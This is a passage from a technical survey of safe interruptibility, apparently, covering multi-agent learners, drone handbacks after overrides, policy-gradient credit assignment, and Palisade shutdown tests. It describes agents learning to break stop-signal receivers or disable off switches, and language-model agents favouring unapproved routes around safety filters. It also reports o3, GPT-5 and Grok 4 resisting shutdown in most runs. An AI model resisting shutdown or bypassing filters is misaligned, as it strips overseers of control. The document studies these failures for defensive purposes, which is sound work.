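| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 |

Once θ passes about 0.47, each agent does better by matching the action that the other's button forces, which is 1 for a and 0 for b. If the interruptions then stop, a plays 1 and b plays 0, so they earn nothing until they relearn. Two agents that had never been interrupted would have learned to play the same action.

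The last column of the table is for agents that can see each other's actions. These agents, called joint action learners, keep a separate value for each combination of actions. When both agents play 0, the reward is always 1, so θ has no effect on that combination's value. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a suitable update, such as Q-learning's or Safe Sarsa's, have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough (Theorem 2). Ordinary Sarsa doesn't qualify because the next action in its update depends on θ.

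Even with correct values, the agents need some way of agreeing on an action, because both playing 0 and both playing 1 are worth 1. If a guesses b's next move from b's past actions, the interruptions influence a again through that guess. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest minimax, which assumes that the other agent will do whatever is worst. This ignores b's interruptions, but the safest choice in the matching game is to play each action half the time. Two agents that do so match only half the time, so they get only half the possible reward.

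Joint action learning also requires many more values as the number of agents grows. With ten agents that have four actions each, it requires about a million values per state, whereas an agent that learns separately needs only four.

### When discarding interrupted steps works

Separate learners can recover the property if they receive a signal after each step indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and leave the interrupted steps out of their updates. In the matching game, b follows its own policy in the remaining steps, so a's values are the same as they would be without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, given a suitable update and enough exploration (Theorem 4).

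This seems to conflict with Orseau and Armstrong, who warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The example they cite, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, deletes whole episodes. In the warehouse version with the ramp, an operator stopped the robot in the flooded yard, and deleting those episodes made the ramp look safer than it was. Even if the operator stops the robot on only 40% of its visits to the flooded yard, the ramp appears to be worth 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This is just above the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot still makes the wrong choice.

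El Mhamdi and colleagues instead delete only the interrupted steps. They remove the interrupted step inside the yard and keep every step over the ramp, including those from the half of the trips that end in the flooded yard. The value of the ramp is then correct, provided that the robot sometimes ignores the button in the yard and so learns the yard's value.

Their proof also requires that knowing whether a step was interrupted doesn't help predict the reward or the next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. If someone labelled a step "interrupted" because it had ended in the flooded yard, deleting that step would hide the yard from the learner, just as deleting the episode does.

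A safety filter creates a different problem because it intervenes based on the intended action. Suppose b prefers 0 and a filter changes every 0 into 1. Deleting the filtered steps leaves only the steps where b explored and picked 1, so a learns to expect that b always plays 1. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the decision to interrupt not depend on the action the agent has just chosen, though it may depend on the situation. An engineer can therefore discard the steps an operator interrupted if the interruptions meet this condition, but shouldn't discard the steps a filter changed.

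Even where deletion is valid, it can remove most of the data. In the matching game with θ = 0.9, neither agent is interrupted on only 1% of steps, and with five agents this would fall to one step in 100,000. Another NIPS reviewer called the method overly strong, and it does seem possible to relax it. Agent a's own interruptions do not distort what it learns about its executed action, so a could also keep the steps on which only a was interrupted. It would then keep 10% of the data in the two-agent game.

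The signal is also harder to arrange on a road than in a simulation. Bob's car would have to receive it whenever Adam braked by hand, and the two cars might come from different manufacturers. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that safe interruptibility may be impossible if agents don't communicate, and that cars would need a common standard for it. If Bob's car did discard every step on which Adam braked, it would never learn how suddenly the car ahead can slow down, which would be a problem if people go on braking after training. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how large these effects would be in real traffic.

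### When the agent has a memory

The warehouse robot easily resumes work after a stop. It sees that it is still in the loading bay, looks up the best action there and goes forward. But a robot that can't see everything it needs has to remember some of it, and an override affects what it remembers.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated drone. The drone flies at constant speed across a square 20 metres wide and controls only how sharply it turns. It has to reach a destination without hitting any of ten other aircraft. It sees at most the nearest three, and its information about them is often out of date or missing. It sees the destination for five steps at a time, then loses sight of it for the next 40. A network without memory reached the destination only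 about 10% of the time, even with just three other aircraft.

The successful policies were recurrent, meaning that the network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Each observation updates the hidden state, and the network computes its action from it. While a pilot or safety system flies the drone, the network keeps receiving observations, updating its hidden state and outputting turns that the drone does not execute.

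Conrad and colleagues extend the modified-action MDP to cover this. The underlying task becomes partially observable, and the action-selection function becomes

P_A(a | π_t, H_t)

where H_t is the whole history of observations and actions up to time t. An override can therefore depend on past events, which Langlois and Everitt would have had to include in the state. A supervisor may also know parts of the history that the policy does not, such as another aircraft's flight plan. Conrad and colleagues add a function for the probability that the supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps. They assume that overrides always work once training is over, so θ is 1.

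### What happens after handback

To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues ran each simulated mission twice with the same starting conditions and random seed. The policy flew alone in one run, and a scripted supervisor took over for part of the other, usually for 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds). They ran 500 pairs for each setting. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of its end, to avoid counting crashes caused by the supervisor against the policy.

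In 15% of all pairs flown with a standard recurrent policy, the interrupted drone collided after handback but the uninterrupted one did not. In 23% of all pairs, the interrupted drone failed its mission and the other succeeded. This policy's training had also included overrides.

Some of the failures counted in these rates are due to chance. Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of missions, and an override changes which missions succeed but not how many. The interrupted drone would still fail where the uninterrupted one succeeded in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, and the reverse would happen equally often. The rates leave out missions that succeeded only with the override, so they do not measure net harm.

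Several tests suggest that the memory is part of the cause. Conrad and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict facts about the flight from the hidden state, with a score of 1 for perfect prediction. Without an override, the score for the drone's current position was at least 0.80. After an override, scores generally fell, most for past events and the policy's next action. New observations help restore information about the present, but not lost information about the past. Missions failed more often when more information had become unreadable, with failure rates of 54% in the worst-affected quarter of flights and 39% in the least-affected quarter.

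To test the cause more directly, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory (hidden state) of an interrupted drone at handback into the matching drone that had flown undisturbed. The second drone was in the right place and had the right current observation, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%. If this means percentage points, the rise is much smaller than the 15% in the main comparison, although the settings differed. Much of the harm probably comes from where the supervisor leaves the drone.

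The two causes also reinforce each other. A disturbed memory leads to different turns, which change what the drone sees and so disturb its memory again. When Conrad and colleagues gave both networks identical observations after handback, their hidden states quickly became more alike. In real flights, where each drone saw the results of its own turns, the hidden states converged much more slowly.

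One long override did more harm than several short ones. Four overrides of five steps each made about 30% of missions fail, two of ten steps made 37% fail, and one of 20 steps made 48% fail. However, in a comparison of different supervisors, a 20-step override made at most 30% fail. The absolute rates evidently depend a lot on the set-up, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

The obvious remedies did not reliably help. Hiding or freezing the drone's observations during the override gave no consistent benefit, and clearing its memory at handback made collisions more frequent because it also erased information the drone still needed. Handing control over gradually can be worse than doing it at once. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) tested four ways to transfer control from a human driver to a learned copilot, and blending their commands was the least safe. If one steers left around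 an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command takes the car straight into it.

### Telling the memory about the override

Conrad and colleagues instead told the network what was happening. At each step, their three new designs receive the network's own previous proposal and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. The designs differ in how this information reaches the memory:

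- **Dual-feature:** the network processes the flight information and the override information separately at first, then stores both in one memory.
- **Dual-memory:** each kind of information has its own memory, and the network combines them only when it chooses an action.
- **Gated:** the override information strengthens, weakens or shifts the flight information before it enters the memory.

All three helped, and none performed worse than the standard policy on flights without an override.

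| Overrides | Measure | Standard policy | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled | Missions lost | 23% | 7–14% |
| More likely as traffic gets closer | Missions lost | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | Missions lost | 65% | 21–25% |

For scheduled overrides, Conrad and colleagues report that the best design reduced collisions after handback by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, or about 11 fewer collisions and 16 fewer such failures per 100 pairs.

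The dual-memory design was the weakest overall. When a supervisor took over every time another aircraft came within 2 metres, that design lost about 47% of missions, little better than the standard policy. The dual-feature design, which is the simplest, lost 24%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the flag, and less from storing it in an elaborate way.

The evidence is preliminary. Conrad and colleagues leave tests with more training seeds to future work, and the 500 pairs of flights do not measure how much the results would change if the same network were trained again. The ranking of the three designs could easily change. The human test used one operator and 40 flights per design, and the operator chose when and how to intervene, so the overrides were not identical across designs. The drones also flew in only two dimensions.

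### Not resisting an override and resuming safely after one

A drone could accept every override and still crash two seconds after getting control back. Another could resume perfectly and also learn to fly where the pilot's signal can't reach it. An engineer therefore has to check for both problems, and the tests and remedies are different:

| | Not resisting | Resuming safely |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | The agent avoids the operator or disables the switch | The agent acts on a misleading memory |
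| Remedy | Keep overrides out of the value estimates | Tell the memory about overrides and practise handbacks |
| Test | Change the overrides during training and compare the learned policies | Run matched missions with and without an override |

Conrad and colleagues tested only the second property. Their training method doesn't adjust the policy's proposals on overridden steps, because the drone didn't carry them out. But its value estimates use the rewards that followed, so an action just before an override still gets credit or blame for the results of what the supervisor did next. This caused little trouble in training, because the overrides came at random times and the drone could do little to avoid them except arrive early. If the overrides depended on the drone's behaviour during training, the same method could train the drone to plan around the supervisor.

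Observing overrides does not in itself make an agent resist them. Suppose an engineer adds the flag to the state of the Q-learning robot in the loading bay and records executed actions. "Forward" delivers the parcel whether or not the operator stopped the robot a moment ago, so its value is 1 with the flag on or off, and the robot has no incentive to avoid the next stop.

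## Policy-gradient training and language-model agents

Developers train current language models with policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of using a table of action values, as in Q-learning. The two main papers on modified actions don't settle how these methods respond to modification. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure that policy search could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on the bandit that inverts the agent's choices. They report that it behaves differently from every other algorithm they analysed, and leave a precise account to future work. The derivations below apply the standard REINFORCE formula to modified actions and don't appear in either paper.

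Suppose the agent has an adjustable score z_k for each action k and chooses actions with softmax probabilities, π(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If an episode has one step and earns reward R, REINFORCE changes every score by

Δz_k = η R ( 1[a = k] − π(k) )

where a is the action that the learner credits and 1[a = k] is 1 if a is k and 0 otherwise. A positive reward raises the score of the credited action and lowers the others. If nothing modifies the actions, the average update, leaving out the learning rate η, is

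π(k) ( R(k) − J )

where J is the policy's average reward. The scores of better-than-average actions rise and those of worse-than-average actions fall. This expression is also the slope of J with respect to z_k, so small steps in this direction increase the average reward.

When an operator overrides the agent, the action a could be either the one the agent intended or the one executed. For Q-learning, this choice determined whether the agent responded to the operator or ignored it. For REINFORCE, using the intended action again produces an agent that responds to the operator, but using the executed action does not produce one that ignores the operator.

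### Crediting the intended action

Suppose the agent draws a from its policy and the override turns it into b with probability m(b | s, a). The probability of a whole episode is then a product of three kinds of factor, one of each per step:

- π(a_t | s_t), the agent's choice
- m(b_t | s_t, a_t), the override
- P_S(s_{t+1} | s_t, b_t), the environment's response

If m does not change with the policy, only the first kind depends on the scores, so the slope of the episode's log-probability is the sum of the slopes of log π(a_t | s_t). Multiplying that sum by the episode's return and averaging gives the slope of the expected return, which is also REINFORCE's average update. Computing the update therefore doesn't require knowing m or even that an override exists.

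REINFORCE with intended actions therefore increases the return the agent actually obtains, as the evolution strategy does. In the aisle with the speed governor, the robot learns to drive slowly. In the loading bay, it responds to frequent stops by breaking the stop-signal receiver or taking another route.

The result changes if the override depends on the whole policy, because the second kind of factor then also depends on the scores, and REINFORCE leaves out its slope. In the inverting bandit, the executed arm depends on the policy's probabilities but not on which arm the agent drew. Every intended arm therefore appears to earn the same average reward J, so the average update is π(k)(J − J) = 0 and the policy only drifts at random.

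Simulation-Oversight has a similar gap. REINFORCE credits the actions in each episode only with that episode's return, so it does not connect exploiting in simulation with the aborts in other episodes. It should therefore learn the same policy as Empirical Sarsa.

### Crediting the executed action

If the learner credits the executed action instead, a comes from P_A and the average update is

P_A(k) R(k) − π(k) J, where J = Σ_b P_A(b) R(b)

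This is generally not the slope of the policy's reward, either with the override or without it. Training on it can even lower both rewards.

For example, put the robot in the loading bay and let x be the probability that it chooses "forward" and not "stop". The operator stops it on 90% of steps, so "forward" takes effect with probability 0.1x and then earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the value v of being in the bay satisfies

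v = 0.1x + 0.9 (1 − 0.1x) v, so v = x / (1 + 0.9x)

For tasks with several steps, the return from each step onwards replaces R. The average update to the score for "forward" is then 0.1x − xv. If the robot always chooses "forward", the average update is 0.1 − 0.53 = −0.43, so training makes "forward" less likely. The update reaches zero when the robot chooses "forward" on only about 11% of steps (x ≈ 0.11), and the move then takes effect on about 1% of steps.

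"Forward" is the best choice in the bay with or without the operator. The robot learns to choose it less often because a delivery eventually follows each stop. The learning algorithm receives a positive return after "stop" and treats the stop as the robot's own choice. Since the operator makes most of the stops, the robot is in effect learning to imitate the operator.

A common refinement is to subtract a baseline c from every return. In ordinary training, this reduces the noise without changing the average update. With executed actions, however, it adds −c (P_A(k) − π(k)) to the average update, which is zero only if the override leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the baseline is v, the average update becomes

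P_A(k) ( Q(k) − v )

where Q(k) is the expected return after k takes effect. For "forward" this is 0.1x(1 − v), which is positive. For "stop" it is negative, because stopping and carrying on is worth only 0.9v. The robot now learns always to choose "forward". A setting that engineers normally choose to reduce noise has reversed what the robot learns.

### REINFORCE's result on the inverting bandit

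The same formulas give predictions for the inverting bandit, whose three arms pay 1, 0 and −1.

| Credited action | Baseline | Predicted policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | None | Random drift | Varies |
| Executed | None | 1, 0, 0 | −0.46 |
| Executed | Average reward | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | −0.58 |
| Reported by Langlois and Everitt | Not stated | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | −0.54 |

None of the predictions matches the reported policy. At the reported probabilities, crediting the executed action without a baseline changes the three scores by about 0.43, 0.27 and −0.69 on average. The first arm's score should therefore keep rising relative to the second's until the policy always chooses the first arm. A constant baseline would have to be about −5.5 to keep these two arms in balance at those probabilities, which is far outside the range of the rewards.

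The third arm does fit, because both versions with executed actions drive its probability to zero. Random drift would not clearly explain why the first arm ended at 51% and the third at 0%. This suggests that the experiment credited executed actions, as the paper's Q-learning and Sarsa agents do. The paper describes the settings of its other four agents but not those of REINFORCE, so this is best checked in the code that Langlois published.

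The reported probabilities are also averages over the final policies of separate training runs. About half the runs could have ended on the first arm and half on the second, with no single agent learning the mixture. Such runs would earn about −0.24 on average. A single agent with the averaged probabilities would earn the reported −0.54, but that figure may have been calculated from the averages. The individual policies would show whether each agent learned the mixture and whether learning had finished.

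### Putting the override inside the policy

An engineer who knows how the override works can avoid the mismatch by treating the executed distribution as the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes this approach with a shield that estimates the probability that each action is safe. The shielded policy is

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

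where P_π(safe | s) is the probability that an action drawn from π is safe. Suppose the robot's policy is forward with probability 0.6, left with 0.3 and right with 0.1. If forward is safe with probability 0.1 and the others are certainly safe, the shielded policy goes forward with probability 0.13, left with 0.65 and right with 0.22.

The method then uses π⁺ in place of π in the gradient. The credited action now comes from the distribution that the learner differentiates, so the average update is the gradient of the return actually obtained. This remains true when the override depends on the policy, provided the override changes smoothly and the learner can calculate it. On the inverting bandit, such a learner would look for the policies that the evolution strategy found. It would also have both adversarial incentives, because it maximises the same return. According to *Safe Reinforcement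 Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a shielded policy of this kind works with any policy-gradient method, including PPO.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy several times from one batch of experience. It weights each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits how much the training objective can gain from changing this ratio. If the recorded actions are the executed ones but the ratio uses the agent's own probabilities, the ratio corrects for the wrong distribution. The limit slows the resulting error but doesn't remove it, because each new batch can add to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns of this mismatch when a filter intervenes often. It adds a training term that draws the policy's proposals towards the filtered actions, so the agent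 learns to anticipate the filter.

PPO also has a critic, which usually estimates the value of each state from the returns the agent obtained, and those returns reflect the effects of the operator's stops. A2C, which learned to disable the off switch, also has a critic trained this way.

A different critic would make a policy-gradient agent ignore the operator. Suppose the critic learns action values from executed actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, and takes each next action from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. The learner then draws an action from its own policy and weights the update by the critic's value for it, whatever the operator did. The average update in state s is

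π(k | s) ( Q(s, k) − Σ_j π(j | s) Q(s, j) )

Once the critic is accurate, this expression does not contain P_A. The operator affects only how often the agent visits each state and how quickly the critic learns. With a table of scores and enough exploration, the loading-bay robot would cross the bay as if no one were watching. Orseau and Armstrong's doubt about policy search therefore seems fairly easy to answer for methods with an action-value critic. It is much harder to answer for methods that use only an episode's total reward, as much language-model training does.

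### A blocked tool call

A language model produces text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token given the state, which is the text so far. A language-model agent can also use tools by writing commands in a fixed format. A surrounding program runs each command and adds the result to the text. If a safety filter blocks a command, the program adds an error message instead.

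Here, the tokens the model writes are the intended action, and the filter that blocks commands is part of the environment. As in the first case above, training code normally calculates the gradient from those tokens, whether or not the program ran the command. If the filter's decision depends only on the command and the text so far, the average update follows the return actually obtained, so training teaches the agent to respond to the filter.

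How the agent responds to the filter depends on the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a coding task and 0 otherwise. Its usual command would finish the task, but the filter blocks it 90% of the time, and the attempt then fails. Asking a person for approval works 80% of the time, and reaching the same result by an unapproved route works 85% of the time. The three choices earn 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85 on average, so training favours the unapproved route. If approval worked 90% of the time, training would favour asking, so whether the agent learns to bypass the filter depends on a difference of a few percentage points in how often each route succeeds.

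If being blocked by the filter doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent can try something else, training gives it little incentive to stop issuing the blocked command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) similarly concludes that agents trained behind a shield may keep unsafe actions in their final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

How the developer treats interrupted attempts also matters. A common baseline for language models is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model starts by using two methods equally often. Method A earns a reward of 1, but an operator interrupts half of the attempts that use it. Method B earns 0.8 and is never interrupted.

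| Interrupted attempts | Average reward of A | Average reward of B | Baseline | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | B |
| Discarded | 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | A |

In the first row the model learns to avoid the operator, and in the second it learns what it would have learned without an operator. Discarding interrupted attempts is therefore an easy way to move this kind of training towards indifference. But, as with the flooded yard in the warehouse example, if the operator interrupts the attempts that are going badly, discarding them makes a reckless method look good.

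These calculations treat the scores for different situations as separate. A language model computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so what it learns from one blocked command may change its behaviour towards other commands, other filters or a request to shut down. The analysis shows which behaviour training rewards, but not how far that behaviour will spread to other situations.

### The shutdown tests by Palisade Research

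The best-known evidence on how language models respond to being stopped comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their experiment and disputes what it shows. The models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

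Of the 13 models, the three most capable were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers then added instructions about shutdown to the prompt:

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown has priority over literally any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

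*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that resistance to shutdown is largely a problem with Grok 4, a model people already thought unusually risky, and that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair reading of the runs in which models were told that shutdown takes priority over the task. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time. Whether the finding concerns one model or three depends on whether operators should have to give the instruction.

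The drop to 0% and 2% suggests that GPT-5 and o3 were not resisting out of a strong desire to survive, which should not vanish when a user adds a sentence to the prompt. Their results fit better with a conflict between two requests, to finish the questions and to accept the shutdown, in which the models gave more weight to the first until someone told them otherwise. Grok 4 is harder to explain this way, since its rate fell only from 72% to 67% even though the second instruction removed most of the ambiguity. Palisade said that "we don't have robust explanations" for such resistance, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*.

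*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interruption, points out that models were consistently more likely to resist a shutdown command in the system prompt than one in the user's message. This was unexpected because developers usually put their most authoritative instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user writes anything. The paper concludes that an instruction, however firmly phrased, is only one more factor in the model's decision.

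That conclusion matches the structure of a modified-action MDP. A shutdown message is part of the agent's observations, and complying with it is an intended action. An action modification occurs only when something outside the model ends the process or replaces the model's command. The Palisade test therefore measures whether a model complies with a request and leaves the shutdown mechanism alone, not whether a model learns a different policy when an operator repeatedly stops it during training.

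### Other tests, and what counts as resistance

Such tests often use artificial situations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by turning existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. The records come from two benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from the logs of real developers. The seven models tested include GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. The researchers also examined how easily the models could recognise the tests as tests, and what reasons they gave for not complying. One reason was that the task took priority, as one would expect from training that rewards finished tasks. But the same policy generates both the stated reasons and the behaviour, and the reasons may not describe what caused the behaviour.

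Other researchers have asked models about shutdown without giving them a task. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. They also found that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts these findings and adds a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has an objective, motive or intention to preserve itself.

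The comparison by Perez and colleagues is more informative about training than most because the amount of RLHF varied, but it doesn't show that RLHF gave the models a reason to avoid interruptions. The people judging the answers may have preferred a confident, engaging character, and such a character may say that it would rather continue even if no operator interrupted anything during training.

The definitions of resistance also differ too much to compare the rates directly. The Palisade researchers counted a model as resisting only if it kept answering questions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a much broader definition that includes pleading, bargaining, asking the user to object on the model's behalf, or merely stating a wish to avoid being shut down. A model that says it would prefer to continue and then stops at once would be resisting under the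 second definition but not the first. The first definition matters more for the safety of an off switch.

*The Law of Stop* lists three limits of the experiments it reviews. The dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect a test, and nobody has measured how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It concludes that the experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that it is common. A model that suspects a test might resist less because it thinks someone is watching, or resist more because it treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

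### From a training objective to a trained model

None of these tests isolates the effect of the training objective. Each frontier model was trained on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, then with one or more kinds of reinforcement learning, and companies differ in how they carry out each stage. When Grok 4 resists more often than GPT-5, the difference could come from any of these stages. The tests also provide little evidence about whether anyone interrupted the models during training or, if so, how the developers assigned credit for those episodes.

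A trained language model can also have information about overrides it has never experienced. Unlike the Q-learning robot, it has been trained on text about off switches, shutdown scripts and fictional machines that resist being shut down, and its prompt can include a message that describes what the next command will do. It can act on such a message the first time it receives one. Yudkowsky's objection that safe interruptibility doesn't help with an agent that foresees its first interruption is therefore a serious one here. Keeping interruptions out of the gradient would not remove this information.

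A model might also learn this behaviour from training on other subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* targets resistance to shutdown, among other behaviours, and forbids 32 related words and phrases, including "off switch", "deactivate" and "survival". This restriction makes sense only if a model might learn the behaviour from data that never mention it. In that case, an engineer could not detect the risk by searching the training data for those words.

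The training objective doesn't reliably predict an agent's behavior either. Intended-action training gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped whenever that increases its reward, yet GPT-5 stopped in every run once the prompt told it to comply. Training may have rewarded following instructions more consistently than finishing tasks, or the model may never have encountered a situation in which avoiding a stop increased its reward. The objective limits what training rewards, but a model can still learn many different policies that earn nearly the same reward on its training tasks.

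A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, divided into three groups. The first group would have no interruptions. An operator would interrupt some attempts in the other two groups, and the researchers would score the interrupted attempts as 0 in the second group and discard them in the third. The operator would have to interrupt some methods more often than others, as in the example with methods A and B, since otherwise all three groups would have the same reason to choose each method. The researchers would then compare which methods the groups chose and how they responded to a shutdown message that none of the copies had seen in training. If the second group avoided the operator during its tasks but accepted the message as readily as the others, the training objective would have shaped that habit without producing a general resistance to being stopped.

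## Putting interventions into the reward

Scoring an interrupted attempt as 0 already makes the interruption part of the reward. Some designers do this on purpose. Robot engineers often subtract a penalty whenever a person takes over, so that the robot learns to need less help. Researchers who worry about agents resisting shutdown instead adjust the reward so that the agent doesn't lose reward by being stopped.

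### Takeovers as a negative signal

RLIF, a method Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the robot a negative reward whenever an intervention begins and trains it off-policy. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), this relaxes the usual assumption that the person's corrections are close to ideal. The person only has to recognise bad behaviour and interrupt it.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder penalty on a real robot arm. The arm starts with a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations and learns a correction to add to each of its movements. A success earns a reward of 10 and a failure −2. When the operator takes over, training subtracts 0.05 from the reward of the robot's last step, 0.03 from the step before and 0.018 from the one before that. Earlier steps lose less because they are less likely to have caused the problem.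 Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the penalties total at most 0.2 per episode.

On the easy task of inserting a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, had not converged, and still needed frequent help. This may be partly because the method's value estimates don't account for overrides, since its critic learns from executed actions and takes the next action from the robot's own policy. The operator also steps in before most failures, so the log contains few examples of what the robot's mistakes lead to, and the penalty supplies some of the missing information.

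*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also penalises each human intervention in its objective, but it reduces interventions by a different mechanism. A learned module detects stalled progress, takes control itself, and steers the robot towards a state that led to success before. Across five tasks, adding the module to an existing method cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, which could be chance, since each figure comes from only 100 test episodes.

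The successor system, UniIntervene++, does penalize the use of help, but the penalty applies to a separate scheduler that decides whether the robot's policy or one of two automated helpers has control. Lin and colleagues leave the policy's objective unchanged. They report a success rate of about 90%, with people intervening less than 1% of the time. Neither the policy nor the scheduler receives a specific penalty when a person takes over, so this design reduces human work without directly rewarding the robot for avoiding people.

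### The lander that never lands

A robot can avoid interventions without learning its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander. A simulated supervisor stops the lander when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, since only fast descents near it trigger a stop.

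Their analysis explains why this happens. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s, and let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends on that combination, with later steps discounted. The intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, possibly in many dimensions. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, the points that minimize it form a corner, an edge or a larger face of the polytope. Pronovost and colleagues call this the minimal-intervention face. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best policy, the face is a single point, so avoiding interventions solves the task. But if the supervisor reacts to only one bad action in one state, the face is large and contains many useless policies.

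Suppose the warehouse robot can drive through the loading bay fast, drive through it slowly, or stay at its charger, and the operator stops it only when it drives fast. The intervention rate is zero for the last two choices and any mixture of them, so a penalty on interventions alone doesn't favor either. RLIF also rewards randomness in the policy, so the robot would drive slowly half the time and stay at its charger the other half.

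To choose better, Pronovost and colleagues start from a prior policy π₀ that is useful but far from optimal, such as one that imitates demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises

E Σ γ^t ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π ‖ π₀) )

where KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in the current state are from the prior's, and ω sets how much that distance matters. For a single choice, the solution multiplies each prior probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a small ω such as the 0.001 they used for the lander, this removes the behaviour that triggers a stop and keeps the proportions of the rest:

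| Behaviour | Operator stops it | Prior policy | Penalty alone (RLIF) | Penalty and prior (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Always | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drive slowly | Never | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Stay at charger | Never | 2% | 50% | 5% |

The lander experiments show a similar advantage. In these tests the simulated supervisor compared each action with an optimal policy and stopped the lander if the action was too much worse. The researchers then made the supervisor slow or unreliable:

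| Supervisor | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 90% of successful runs needlessly | 67% | 91% |
| Stops 99% of successful runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, with margins of around 20 percentage points in most rows, so its rise from 62% to 67% is little evidence of a real increase. RIFT's advantage is clear except in the last row, where needless stops ended almost every run before the lander could learn from the run's later stages.

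RIFT depends on the prior containing something useful about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from the intervention signal alone, the prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it. They also prove that whenever the minimal-intervention face contains more than one point, no rule for choosing among them is best for every possible task. In the warehouse, if the prior had stayed at the charger 38% of the time and driven slowly 2% of the time, RIFT would have produced a robot that almost always stayed at the charger.

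### The incentive that indifference was meant to remove

A safely interruptible agent learns the task as it would be without interruptions, and a penalty for interruptions changes that task. The effect depends on which step receives the penalty. In the loading bay example, the operator stops the Q-learning robot on 90% of the steps it begins there.

If the engineer subtracts a penalty c from the overridden step and the log records executed actions, the penalty lowers only the value of "stop". "Forward" in the bay is still worth 1 and going across is still worth 0.9, so the robot crosses as before. But if the penalty applies to the robot's own last step before the takeover, as in Res-HIL, the value of going across becomes

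0.9 × 1 − 0.9c

which is below the 0.81 for going round if c is more than 0.1. If a pallet then lengthens the way round by one step, breaking the stop-signal receiver becomes the best plan, as it did for the reward maximiser. A penalty of just over a tenth of the delivery reward therefore gives a Q-learning robot the incentive that its objective had left out.

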